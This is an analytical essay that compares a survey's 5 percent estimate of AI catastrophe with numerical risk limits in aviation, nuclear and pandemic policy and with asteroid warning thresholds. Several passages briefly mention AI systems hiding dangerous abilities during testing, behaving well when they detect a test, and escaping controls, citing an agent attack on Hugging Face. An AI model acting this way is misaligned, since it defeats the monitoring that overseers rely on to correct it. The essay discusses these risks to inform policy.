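HSE calls a risk just below the limit "tolerable", which is not the same as acceptable. People put up with a tolerable risk for the sake of some benefit, on the understanding that the operator will reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE suggests 1 in a million a year as the level below which it would usually ask for little further action. Most hazards are far below the upper limit. In the late 1990s, for example, gas use killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Great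 Britain.

HSE also regards an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial plants stood close to homes. After Parliament discussed the danger, ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. The criterion therefore applies a political decision about one place to other sites. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major hazard sites, adds that HSE's policy is not to enforce reductions in risks that are purely societal. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees British nuclear sites, still treats the tolerability of risk as central to its decisions.

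### Converting the survey answer to an annual hazard

HSE's limit is a yearly risk of death, while the hundred-year version of the survey question produced a median of 5 percent for a whole century. At a constant annual hazard *h*, (1 − *h*)^100 has to equal 95 percent, so

*h* = 1 − 0.95^(1/100) ≈ 0.00051.

That is 1 in 1,950 a year. If the same 5 percent risk is spread over the next 20 years, the exponent becomes 1/20 and the hazard rises to about 0.26 percent a year, or 1 in 390.

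If every case of extinction or disempowerment killed everyone, each person alive would face a yearly risk of 1 in 1,950 over the century, about five times HSE's limit for the public. The table repeats the calculation for the lower probabilities someone might reach after discounting the survey.

| Total probability | Period | Annual hazard | Compared with 1 in 10,000 (public limit) | Compared with 1 in 100,000 (new nuclear stations) |
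|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 years | 1 in 1,950 | 5 times | 51 times |
| 5% | 20 years | 1 in 390 | 26 times | 256 times |
| 1% | 100 years | 1 in 9,950 | equal | 10 times |
| 1% | 20 years | 1 in 1,990 | 5 times | 50 times |
| 0.1% | 100 years | 1 in 99,950 | one-tenth | equal |
| 0.1% | 20 years | 1 in 19,990 | half | 5 times |

If the risk is discounted to 0.1 percent over a century, or about 1 in 100,000 a year, it no longer breaks the limit for an ordinary industrial plant. But it is still ten times HSE's 1 in a million a year, so a regulator following HSE's approach would still expect developers to reduce it wherever reasonably practicable.

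The assumption that every case means death matters as much as the discount. If everyone dies in a fifth of the cases covered by the 5 percent, the 1 percent rows apply, and the hundred-year risk is almost exactly at the public limit.

Assuming a constant hazard is also a simplification, and nuclear regulators face the same problem on a smaller scale. A staff paper from the NRC (1998) points out that the health objectives are annual averages, although the risk can be substantially higher for short periods, such as during certain maintenance work on a shut-down reactor. The staff suggested that such periods might need their own numerical goal. The risk from AI could be far more uneven, close to zero for years and then several percent in the year when a company first runs a system it can't control. An average over the century would be a poor guide to whether anyone should tolerate that launch.

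### Why the flight-hour comparison misleads

The 5 percent estimate covers a century of risk from every cause, while the aviation limit of one in a billion covers an hour of risk from one kind of fault. Dividing the first by the second gives 50 million, but because they measure different things, this does not show that AI is 50 million times more dangerous than aviation rules allow.

A century has about 877,000 hours, so 5 percent over a century is a hazard of roughly 6 in 100 million per hour. That is about 59 times the FAA's figure for a single failure condition, but lower than the 1 in 10 million per hour that the Concorde officials allowed for all catastrophic system faults together. A passenger who spent every hour of the year on an aircraft that only just met the Concorde limit would have about a 1 in 1,140 chance of dying from such a fault that year, which is higher than the 1 in 1,950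 annual risk equivalent to 5 percent over a century.

Passengers, however, face this risk only while they are flying. Someone who flies 20 hours a year on the same aircraft would have a yearly risk of 1 in 500,000 from system faults, and the survey's hazard is about 250 times higher. Real airliners also have much lower accident rates than those of the 1960s, which the officials used as their starting point. The comparison with aviation still favours people who worry about AI, but only by a factor in the hundreds.

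The NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year is for damage to a reactor's core, not for deaths, so it isn't comparable to HSE's limit for the public, even though the number is the same. A fleet of 100 reactors that exactly met the benchmark would have one core-damage accident per century on average, and such an accident might not kill anyone nearby. The right American comparison is with the NRC's objective for prompt death, about 1 in 2 million a year, which the survey's hazard exceeds about a thousandfold. The factor is 1,000 in the United States but 5 in Britain mostly because the NRC's number is a goal, whereas HSE's is the most it will tolerate.

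### Fifty deaths and eight billion

Each person's yearly risk of death is the same whether a technology kills 1 in every 1,950 people each year or has a 1 in 1,950 chance each year of killing everyone. Most people would consider the second far worse, because nobody would be left to recover. In 1980, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee proposed counting an accident that kills many people at once slightly more heavily than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents.

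Read literally, HSE's criterion for 50 or more deaths would tolerate a 1 percent chance of human extinction over a century, even though the criterion seems to account for the size of a disaster. That chance corresponds to 1 in 9,950 a year, about half the limit of 1 in 5,000. A risk of 1 in 1,950 a year is about two and a half times the limit.

Risk analysts often extend such limits by reducing the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. If an accident that kills 50 people is allowed once in 5,000 years, one that kills 500 is allowed once in 50,000 years. For 8.3 billion deaths, the limit becomes 1 in 830 billion a year, and the survey's hazard is more than 400 million times higher. But hardly any activity could meet that limit or be shown to meet it. Even Stuart Russell's suggested tolerance of 1 in 100 million a year is 8,300 times higher than the limit.

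HSE says that its criteria for multiple deaths apply directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The criteria therefore can't be used to determine how much worse extinction is than a refinery explosion. HSE accepts that society may rule out some activities because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood", but it gives no number for them. The consistency argument is strongest when limited to the individual's risk of death and a factor of five.

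### Calculated risks and guessed ones

Even that comparison is between two different kinds of estimate. An aircraft manufacturer uses tests and service records to estimate how often each component fails, then works out which combinations of failures would bring the aircraft down. It gets to one in a billion largely by multiplying probabilities. If two independent systems each fail about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The manufacturer has to show that the systems really are independent, since one fire or design error might disable both. The survey's 5 percent has no such calculation behind it, and no regulator would certify an aircraft based only on its engineers' guesses that it was safe.

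The limits also apply to activities with known benefits. HSE has a tolerable range because society wants electricity and chemicals, and it notes that electricity kills some people every year but saves many more. More capable AI could also have large benefits, but they are harder to estimate.

Calculated risks are less reliable than they appear. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, compares Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same basic design and owner. The calculated likelihood of an accident was originally about 13 times higher at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah, but recalculations reduced the factor to two. The group also argues that a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors has proved much less reliable in use than estimated in risk assessments.

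Some of the numbers also rely on judgement. In 1988 HSE put the chance of an uncontrolled release from a modern reactor at around 1 in a million a year, then raised this to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 to allow for causes it couldn't quantify, chiefly human error. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, though it promised to do whatever was necessary to keep that risk very low. If AI is dangerous mainly because of what people or systems might do on purpose, reactor calculations leave out the most similar risk, which is deliberate harm.

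These weaknesses make the two kinds of number more alike, but a reactor's operators can still correct their estimates as pumps fail and repairs succeed. The 5 percent estimate has no comparable parts that anyone can check one at a time.

### How nuclear studies use expert judgement

Nuclear engineers ask experts for probabilities when data are lacking, and this is the best precedent for using researchers' opinions about AI. The NRC did so on a large scale in NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of severe accidents at five American plants. It could not, for example, melt down a full-size reactor to measure the pressure at which its containment would burst. Critics objected to the way an earlier draft used experts, so the NRC adopted a more formal procedure for the final version.

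It put each question to a panel of specialists in that subject. The experts were trained to express uncertainty as a probability and to avoid common errors such as overconfidence. They studied the available evidence, had time for their own analyses, and discussed the results. An interviewer then questioned each expert separately. The experts gave a range of values with probabilities attached and explained their reasons. Analysts averaged these distributions and put the results into a model of the whole plant, which calculated the risk to the public.

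Estimates of earthquake risk can depend heavily on how experts are consulted. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each estimated the seismic hazard at reactor sites in the eastern United States, and their average results differed widely. In 1997, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee attributed much of the difference to how the two teams had gathered and combined expert opinion. In the Livermore study, one ground-motion expert's estimates raised the mean sharply, as a few very high answers do in the AI survey.

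The committee set out four levels of study, with more demanding procedures for more important and more disputed questions. At the highest levels, experts who support competing models must defend them in a series of workshops. Other experts evaluate the models and must give fair weight to those they would not have chosen themselves. Independent reviewers follow the work throughout. The result is supposed to represent the full range of views that well-informed specialists would hold after studying the same evidence, so counting existing opinions is not enough.

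ESPAI respondents had no training, no shared evidence and no opportunity to hear objections. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament came closer to providing these. But both projects asked people to judge the final outcome directly, whereas the panels in NUREG-1150 judged narrower physical questions and a model then calculated the overall risk.

A similar study of AI could separately estimate how likely a system is to hide a dangerous ability during testing, how likely monitoring is to catch it trying to escape, and how much damage it could do before anyone stopped it. Experts could check some of these estimates against experiments. The final steps, from a serious loss of control to the end of human power, would remain much less certain, because nobody can model governments and societies as well as engineers can model the physics of a containment building. The study would still show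 which parts of the 5 percent estimate have evidence behind them.

### When nobody can calculate the risk

Nobody has shown whether AI's risk falls within any safety limit, so developers and their critics can each cite the lack of proof in their favour. Aviation and nuclear law mostly supports the critics, because it requires the applicant to satisfy the regulator. Under the same rule, AI developers' inability to calculate the risk would weaken their case for approval.

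But regulators have often licensed things whose risk they couldn't calculate. American officials had no method for calculating the overall risk of a reactor until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. For years before then, they licensed plants anyway, but planned for worse accidents than they expected and required several layers of protection in case one failed.

The FAA still makes exceptions of this kind. It considers the probability of a cabin evacuation impossible to determine because evacuations happen in so many different circumstances. It therefore exempts some emergency equipment from the probability rule and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Manufacturers may also be unable to test every possible state of a complex electronic system, so the FAA lets them rely on "development assurance", a disciplined process of specifying what a system must do, checking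 that the specification is complete, and verifying that faults stay contained. The process has to be stricter where a malfunction would do more harm.

HSE has a policy for cases where conventional risk assessment fails altogether. It applies the precautionary principle if two conditions hold:

- There is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, based on evidence or on a plausible account of the cause, even if the likelihood is remote.
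- The uncertainty is too great for anyone to evaluate the possible outcomes with confidence.

Analysts then construct credible scenarios, sometimes including the worst possible case, and regulate as if these might happen. HSE doesn't treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none, although it gives some weight to a long and thorough search that finds nothing. It can also reject a design on physical grounds, without knowing how often an accident would happen. HSE says it would not have licensed a Chernobyl-type reactor in Britain, because a loss of liquid coolant could speed up the nuclear reaction and send it out of control.

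AI clearly meets the condition about uncertainty, but the condition about good reason is in dispute. HSE asks for similarity to known dangers or a sound theoretical explanation, tested by peer review if necessary, and a survey median is neither. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is better evidence, because it shows that systems can escape controls their developers relied on. But it doesn't show that a future system could defeat everyone's controls. People like Heidy Khlaaf, who ask for claims that evidence could refute, can fairly demand a more detailed account of how that would happen.

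Someone who finds the existing accounts plausible should treat the missing calculation as a reason not to license the most powerful systems, but not a decisive one. Regulators accepted early reactors because applicants could offer substitutes for a calculation, such as a strong containment building, generous safety margins and a reliable way to shut down. AI developers could try to offer equivalents, though a monitor built from the same model as the system it watches would be a weak substitute, since both might fail for the same reason.

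This reasoning holds whether the risk is 5 percent or 0.5 percent, and it applies only to systems that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. But it can lead to a much stronger precaution than it first appears to, because a licensing rule that requires the substitutes is in effect a halt if nobody yet knows how to supply them.

### Numerical limits for AI

As of October 2026, no government, standards body or leading AI company appears to have set a numerical limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. They could choose how to express these thresholds, and the main developers have mostly used capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Under the European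 Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, developers also define levels of risk and say which they accept, but the code does not set a maximum probability.

California's law on frontier AI, also from 2025, uses a threshold for harm close to the one in HSE's criterion for multiple deaths. It defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but unlike HSE's criterion, the law sets no frequency above which it becomes intolerable.

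*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024), makes the most developed case for numerical limits on AI risk. It distinguishes capability thresholds, which describe abilities that make a model too dangerous without further safeguards, from risk thresholds, which limit the risk itself. Under a risk threshold, for example, a model might not be allowed to raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The paper describes risk thresholds as more principled, because a capability matters only for the harm it may lead to, but harder to apply, because estimates of the risk are unreliable.

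Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. For example, a company might decide that its model may add at most 1 in 100,000 a year to the chance of an attack killing a thousand people. It would then estimate how much help a model could give attackers before exceeding that limit, and test for that level of help. The test result would trigger the safeguards, but outsiders could still see what level of risk the company was aiming for. The researchers think regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds, since regulators have more legitimacy than companies, and that these thresholds should play a more direct role in decisions if risk estimates improve.

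Russell has proposed a limit for the worst outcome itself, a chance of 1 in 100 million a year. The survey's hazard of 1 in 1,950 a year is about 51,000 times that limit. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged companies to calculate the chance of losing control of superintelligence before they build it, as physicists had calculated the chance of igniting the atmosphere before the first nuclear test.

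Nobody could verify such limits from a safety record alone. Being 95 percent confident that a constant hazard is below 1 in 10,000 a year would require about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, and Russell's limit would require about 300 million years. Developers would have to use evidence from smaller failures and from tests of each safeguard, as aircraft manufacturers do, and show that the safeguards would not all fail together.

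## Comparing the number with decisions about pandemics and asteroids

Regulators set limits for aircraft and reactors in advance, for hazards that engineers can at least partly calculate. Governments also face new dangers with no such limits and little data, and must decide whether to act before knowing whether the disaster will come. These decisions test premise 3 more directly because they show what officials do when experts give a large disaster a chance of a few percent.

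### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In February 1976, laboratories identified a new flu virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that it had spread among more than 200 recruits, but that nobody found cases in the surrounding communities. In 1976 Sencer was director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, and Millar managed the vaccination programme there.

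A federal committee of vaccination experts met on 10 March. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg later interviewed many of those involved for their history, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They write that most of the experts seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but didn't argue about these odds at the meeting. The committee agreed only that a pandemic was possible and that companies should start making vaccine. That decision was urgent because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters.

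The danger sounded greater as the advice moved up through the government. In his memo to his superiors, Sencer changed the committee's "possibility" to a "strong possibility" and called the situation "go or no go". He listed four options, and Neustadt and Fineberg think he framed three of them to be rejected. President Gerald Ford heard that a pandemic was possible and its probability "unknown". Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, refused to give him a number, though he once offered "one to 99". On 24 March Ford asked invited scientists for a show of hands, and all of them raised their hands. One later regretted not having told him to wait until the threat was real. Ford then announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for every American.

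Between 1 October and 16 December, the programme vaccinated more than 40 million people, twice as many as had ever had a flu vaccine in one season. The pandemic never came, and doctors found only one case of swine flu that autumn that they couldn't trace directly to pigs. Some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis. The risk seemed to be eleven times higher with the vaccine than without it, though still only about 1 in 105,000, with a 1 in 2 million risk of death. A later scientific review, which CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines* summarises, found about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. For 40 million people, these rates come to about 400 extra cases and 20 deaths. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination against swine flu.

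### A wrong decision or an unlucky one?

If the chance of a pandemic was 10 percent, by far the most likely result was that none would occur. Its absence therefore doesn't show that the decision was wrong or that the experts' odds were too high. Similarly, ten years without a disaster would not refute a 5 percent estimate for AI.

The deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome don't settle the matter either. The 1957 flu pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans, according to a table in *Heading Off the Next Pandemic*. A 2 percent chance of a similar pandemic would mean 1,400 expected deaths, far more than the 20 or so that the vaccine caused. Sencer and Millar argue that nobody would have worried much about the side effect if the virus had been spreading.

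The financial case was closer. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion without prevention. A $135 million programme that prevented all of that cost would pay for itself if the chance of an epidemic was above about 2 percent, or about 4.5 percent if it prevented only half. The experts' private odds ranged from below these figures to far above them, so whether the programme was worth the money depended on which experts were right. Using a probability of 10 percent, Schoenbaum and colleagues found that offering vaccine to the whole population was not the best policy. Vaccinating only adults aged 25 and over was worth the money if more than 59 percent of them accepted. The real programme probably fell well short of that rate, since about 40 million people were vaccinated in a population of 216 million.

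Neustadt and Fineberg call the decision a mistake, but they mainly criticize Sencer for combining several decisions into one. Only the manufacturers had a deadline in March. The government could have bought the vaccine then and decided later whether to inject it. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Fineberg compared making the vaccine to buying insurance.

One committee member, Russell Alexander, had asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody answered him. In their closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that officials should have decided in advance what evidence would change their plan and what they would do instead. For example, the officials could have agreed to start vaccinating after a second outbreak of a given size. Without such a rule, Ford had no grounds to reconsider during the summer, because his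 advisers kept telling him that a pandemic was still possible.

Sencer's staff had a serious reason not to wait, because the vaccine took two weeks to work and air travel could spread the virus across the country before clinics had vaccinated enough people. Some sceptical state officials later claimed that they could have planned and finished the vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak, which might have been too slow. But Sencer and Millar note that in 1918 months passed between the first outbreak at an army base in the spring and the widespread outbreaks of late summer. They defend the programme on the principle that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake, though they grant that the decision to begin vaccinating on the basis of the Fort Dix outbreak is open to "serious question and debate".

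Another committee member, Reuel Stallones, explained the decision with a table of four cases. In the table, a vaccination programme protects public health whether or not there is a pandemic, and having no programme leads to avoidable harm if there is one, so the programme can only help. Some arguments for precaution against AI have the same form and the same flaw, which is that they leave out the harm a precaution can do. In 1976 the programme caused paralysis in some people and damaged the CDC's reputation, which Neustadt and Fineberg feared would make the public slower to believe its next warning. A false alarm about AI could damage the credibility of later warnings in the same way.

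Neustadt and Fineberg also think that uncertain numbers can help officials, because experts who give different numbers have to explain why. Sencer and Cooper were proud of refusing to give odds, which they considered unscientific. But if one committee member had said 2 percent and another 20, the committee would have had something to discuss. The wide range of answers in the AI survey could start the same kind of discussion.

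### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Swine flu came from nature, but some researchers deliberately make viruses more transmissible to learn how a pandemic might start. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, works on versions of bird flu that can spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans. This research is meant to help prevent pandemics, but it might cause one if such a virus infected a laboratory worker.

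In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause did not apply to surveillance or vaccine development. The government also asked researchers already doing the restricted work to stop voluntarily. About 18 projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) may have fallen under the definition.

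Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause with a calculation:

1. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, had recorded four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year.
2. Models put the chance that one infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread globally at 5 to 60 percent.
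3. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year of starting a pandemic.

Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world's population and kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected. Their *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research* (2015) puts the toll at 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The expected loss from one laboratory working for one year is therefore between 2,000 and 1.6 million lives.

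Fouchier's estimate was far lower. He concluded that his laboratory would have an accidental infection less than once in a million years, as quoted in NIH's *Combined Public Comments May 2015* (2015). In *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) points to safeguards beyond the usual ones. His staff handle animals in pairs, run all experiments inside closed cabinets and isolators, and are vaccinated against the virus they study.

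The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 2,000, even before accounting for whether an infection would spread. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, 30 laboratories doing this work for ten years would have a 3 to 26 percent chance of causing a pandemic. On Fouchier's figure, the same laboratories would have at most a 0.03 percent chance of even one infection over that period.

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that American laboratories reported no accidental infections with the relevant viruses from 2004 to 2010. But a record of no infections over *n* laboratory-years is compatible with any rate from zero to about 3/*n*. For 2,044 laboratory-years, the upper end is about 0.15 percent, close to their original figure. They add that infections have occurred in or from high-security laboratories in several other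 countries, and that laboratories often fail to report them. Fouchier's safeguards probably make his laboratory safer than average, but no accident record could confirm that they make it thousands of times safer.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also list reasons why their figure may be too high. For example, a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people, and it may kill fewer than 1 percent of those it infects. Both sides were uncertain, but each could point to the step in the calculation where it thought the other was wrong, which nobody can do with the survey's 5 percent.

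The US government never declared either estimate correct, but it stopped funding the work while advisers assessed the risks and benefits. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals case by case. By October 2023 it was considering changes to those rules, and *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO* (Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues, 2023) was among the comments it received. The government issued a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy, and to suspend federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until they had done so.

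This is the closest precedent for the argument about AI, because a government faced with a disputed estimate of similar size stopped an activity before anyone had proved it dangerous. A commentary in Scientific American argued that society had never before knowingly accepted such risks for the sake of experiments. A 5 percent chance of extinction over a century is about 0.05 percent a year, which is in the middle of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for a single laboratory, and extinction would be worse than a pandemic.

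But the pause gave up little. It covered a tiny part of infectious disease research, and Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that the same money could produce similar knowledge by safer means. *A Framework for Tomorrow's Pathogen Research*, a later report from a task force convened by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, recommends that research with pandemic risks have highly probable public health benefits. Developers of frontier AI can claim much larger benefits than the ferret researchers could, and it is less clear what would replace their systems. The precedent therefore supports pausing particular dangerous experiments more strongly than it supports halting the whole field.

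### Preparing for the next pandemic

Pandemics are a problem for premise 3's claim that society refuses much smaller risks, because they are fairly likely and governments often neglect them.

*Heading Off the Next Pandemic* lists four flu pandemics since 1889 that killed about a million people or more. With COVID-19, that makes five in 137 years, or about 3.6 percent a year. Only the 1918 pandemic and COVID-19 killed many more than 2 million people, so the rate for a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 is closer to 1.5 percent a year. This estimate is crude because it is based on two events, and travel and medicine have changed since 1918. Still, it is almost thirty times the annual risk that the survey implies for AI, though the disaster would be far smaller.

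Governments have not prepared as if they took such odds seriously. Years before COVID-19, experts said a flu pandemic was virtually certain within decades. Lipsitch asked why the United States planned to stockpile antiviral drugs for less than 1 percent of its people, when the World Health Organization recommended enough for 25 percent and Britain followed that advice.

So premise 3 is false as a general description of how governments behave. They are strict about risks that a regulator can assign to a company, such as an aircraft maker. They often do little when no one is responsible for a danger and a year without disaster looks the same whether or not anyone prepared. The 1976 programme shows why an official might prefer to do little. Sencer acted on a chance of a few percent and lost his job, but no pandemic came that winter, so officials who had ignored the same chance would have looked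 sensible.

Even if society tolerates a 1.5 percent chance of another COVID-19 every year, it can still have reason to refuse a smaller chance of disaster from AI, because neglecting a danger is different from deciding that it is acceptable. Few people looked back on 2020 and concluded that governments had prepared about the right amount. If that neglect was a mistake, it can't justify neglecting the danger from AI too, and a person who wants consistency can ask for more spending on both.

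The neglect of pandemics does weaken the argument in another way. Anyone who appeals to consistency has to choose which of society's practices to be consistent with, and needs a reason to choose aviation over pandemics. A good reason is that people endorse aviation rules when they think about them, and regret their failure to prepare for pandemics. Premise 3 then becomes a claim about what society should refuse, which is easier to defend than a claim about what it does refuse. Pandemic precautions also compete with AI precautions for money. A government that takes both dangers seriously might save more lives by buying vaccines and masks first, because it knows better what those will achieve.

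### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroid monitoring is a rare case in which governments agreed beforehand what to do about a small chance of disaster. A telescope in Chile first observed asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to severely damage a local region, according to the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*.

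The International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories around the world, issues a formal notice when an impact becomes more than 1 percent likely. In late January 2025, the network put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 at 1.3 percent and notified the United Nations. A second international group, which plans space missions, met soon afterwards. The European Space Agency said that if the chance stayed above 1 percent, this group would advise the UN and might start comparing ways to use spacecraft against the asteroid.

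IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025) records that IAWN would issue another notice if the chance of impact rose above 10 percent, its agreed threshold for planning on the ground, and an all-clear if it fell below 1 percent. Alexander had asked for rules of this kind in 1976.

The probability peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February. Sky at Night Magazine reports that it fell to 1.5 percent the next day and 0.28 percent the day after. By 23 February it was 0.004 percent, or 1 in 26,000, and IAWN (2025) gave the all-clear. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) called the episode an invaluable chance to test the warning procedures. It also gave the asteroid a 1.7 percent chance of hitting the Moon. IAWN's *2024 YR4* reports that observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 reduced that chance to zero.

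ESA (2025) described the rise in February as an expected result of learning more about the orbit. Nobody had made a mistake. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 100 Earth widths long, and that Earth is on the line. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1 percent. Better measurements shorten the line to 33 Earth widths. If Earth is still on it, the chance is about 3 percent. Further measurements shorten the line again, and if it no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

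A sound estimate of 3 percent has a 97 percent chance of eventually falling to zero and a 3 percent chance of rising to 100, so the fall didn't show that the warning had been exaggerated. The network responded to the estimate as it should have, mostly by making more observations, which were cheap and produced an answer almost eight years before the possible impact.

### Could observation settle the AI estimate?

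Astronomers could settle the asteroid's impact probability because they knew the laws that govern its orbit, only had to measure its path more precisely, and did not change that path by observing it. Three centres calculated the probability, and IAWN's *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025) notes that having several observers guarded against bias at any single station.

None of this holds for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object that there is no comparable model, and the outcome also depends partly on how companies and governments respond to the estimates. Developers keep building new systems, so evidence that today's models are safe may not apply to next year's. An AI system might also behave well because it can tell that someone is testing it. More observation could therefore leave the estimate about as uncertain as before.

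Research could still reduce uncertainty about some of the questions behind the estimate, such as whether safeguards that work on one generation of models also work on the next. If researchers recorded beforehand which results would raise or lower their estimates, outsiders could check whether the estimates changed with the evidence. Planners at the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) did something similar when they simulated how an asteroid's impact probability might change, so they could prepare for what came next.

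Such tests would probably be better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. A model that repeatedly escapes its controls would be strong evidence of danger, but a dangerous model might also be good at passing tests. Ruling out the danger would require something closer to astronomers' knowledge of orbits, such as a reliable way to inspect an AI system's goals.

### When to look harder and when to refuse

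IAWN's 1 percent is a threshold for when observatories and governments should pay closer attention. It isn't a judgment about whether a 0.9 percent chance of an impact is tolerable. The British safety regulator's 1 in 10,000 a year is a limit on the risk people should have to tolerate, so an operator who exceeds it has to reduce the risk or stop. Bengio's view that a 1 percent chance of extinction is "not acceptable" is also a limit on tolerable risk, so IAWN's threshold doesn't support it, even though the number is the same.

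The asteroid case therefore strongly supports modest precautions against AI, mainly research, monitoring and disclosure. If a 1 percent chance of damage to one region is enough to alert the United Nations, a much smaller chance of human extinction should be enough to justify studying the risk more closely.

The threshold for acting can also be higher when the action is more expensive or harmful. IAWN waits for a 10 percent chance of impact before planning on the ground. In 1976 the government could have made vaccine at a 2 percent chance of a pandemic and waited for another outbreak before vaccinating people. *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* (Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues, 2009) explains that this is hard in practice because officials have to act early, while the threat still looks modest, accepting a small but nearly certain harm to avoid a large and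 uncertain one.

A laboratory or an AI company can stop work while others assess the risk, whereas an asteroid keeps coming while astronomers study it. The 2014 pause temporarily withheld funding to allow a closer look at the risk, and it didn't require anyone to agree first on how much risk is tolerable. A similar pause for AI would cost far more, and the longer the assessment took, the more the pause would resemble a halt.

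Waiting for a trigger is safe only if the trigger comes early enough. Neustadt and Fineberg accepted that confirming a pandemic like that of 1918 would mean waiting until some people had died, since nobody could predict how deadly a flu virus would be. Most of the world would still be alive to respond to the flu at that point, but whether this would also be true of AI depends on whether serious failures start small. If they do, governments can prepare now and save the most expensive measures for a warning sign agreed in advance. If the first serious loss of control could leave no chance to respond, governments would have to decide on those measures beforehand, with evidence as limited as it was at Fort Dix.

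## Weighing the cost of precaution against the expected loss

Even if a government knows that a disaster is 5 percent likely, it can't choose a precaution without knowing how far a measure would lower the risk, what it would cost, and which benefits of AI people would lose or have to wait for. A cheap measure can be worth taking if it halves even a tiny risk, but a measure that leaves the risk unchanged is worthless even if the risk is 50 percent.

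### A worked example

The value of a statistical life is the amount a government is willing to spend to prevent one expected death. Economists often derive it from wages. If workers want an extra $1,420 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the job, then 10,000 of them together receive an extra $14.2 million for a risk that kills one of them on average. That is the official value for 2025 in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), up from $9.1 million for 2012.

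Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AI will kill all 340 million people in the United States, and a measure cuts that chance by a tenth, to 0.9 percent. The measure saves 340,000 expected lives, worth about $4.8 trillion. If the starting risk is only 0.01 percent, the same cut saves 3,400 expected lives, worth about $48 billion. Even the smaller benefit would justify a lot of safety research, but not much disruption to the American economy.

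The method fails when the risk is large, because a population can't pay more than it has. Eliminating a 5 percent risk would save 17 million expected lives, worth $241 trillion at the official value per life. That is more than eight years of the country's entire output, at a GDP of about $85,000 a person. The $4.8 trillion in the example is affordable at $14,200 a person, but even that figure depends on applying the official value to a change in risk ten times larger than the 1 in 10,000 that economists often study.

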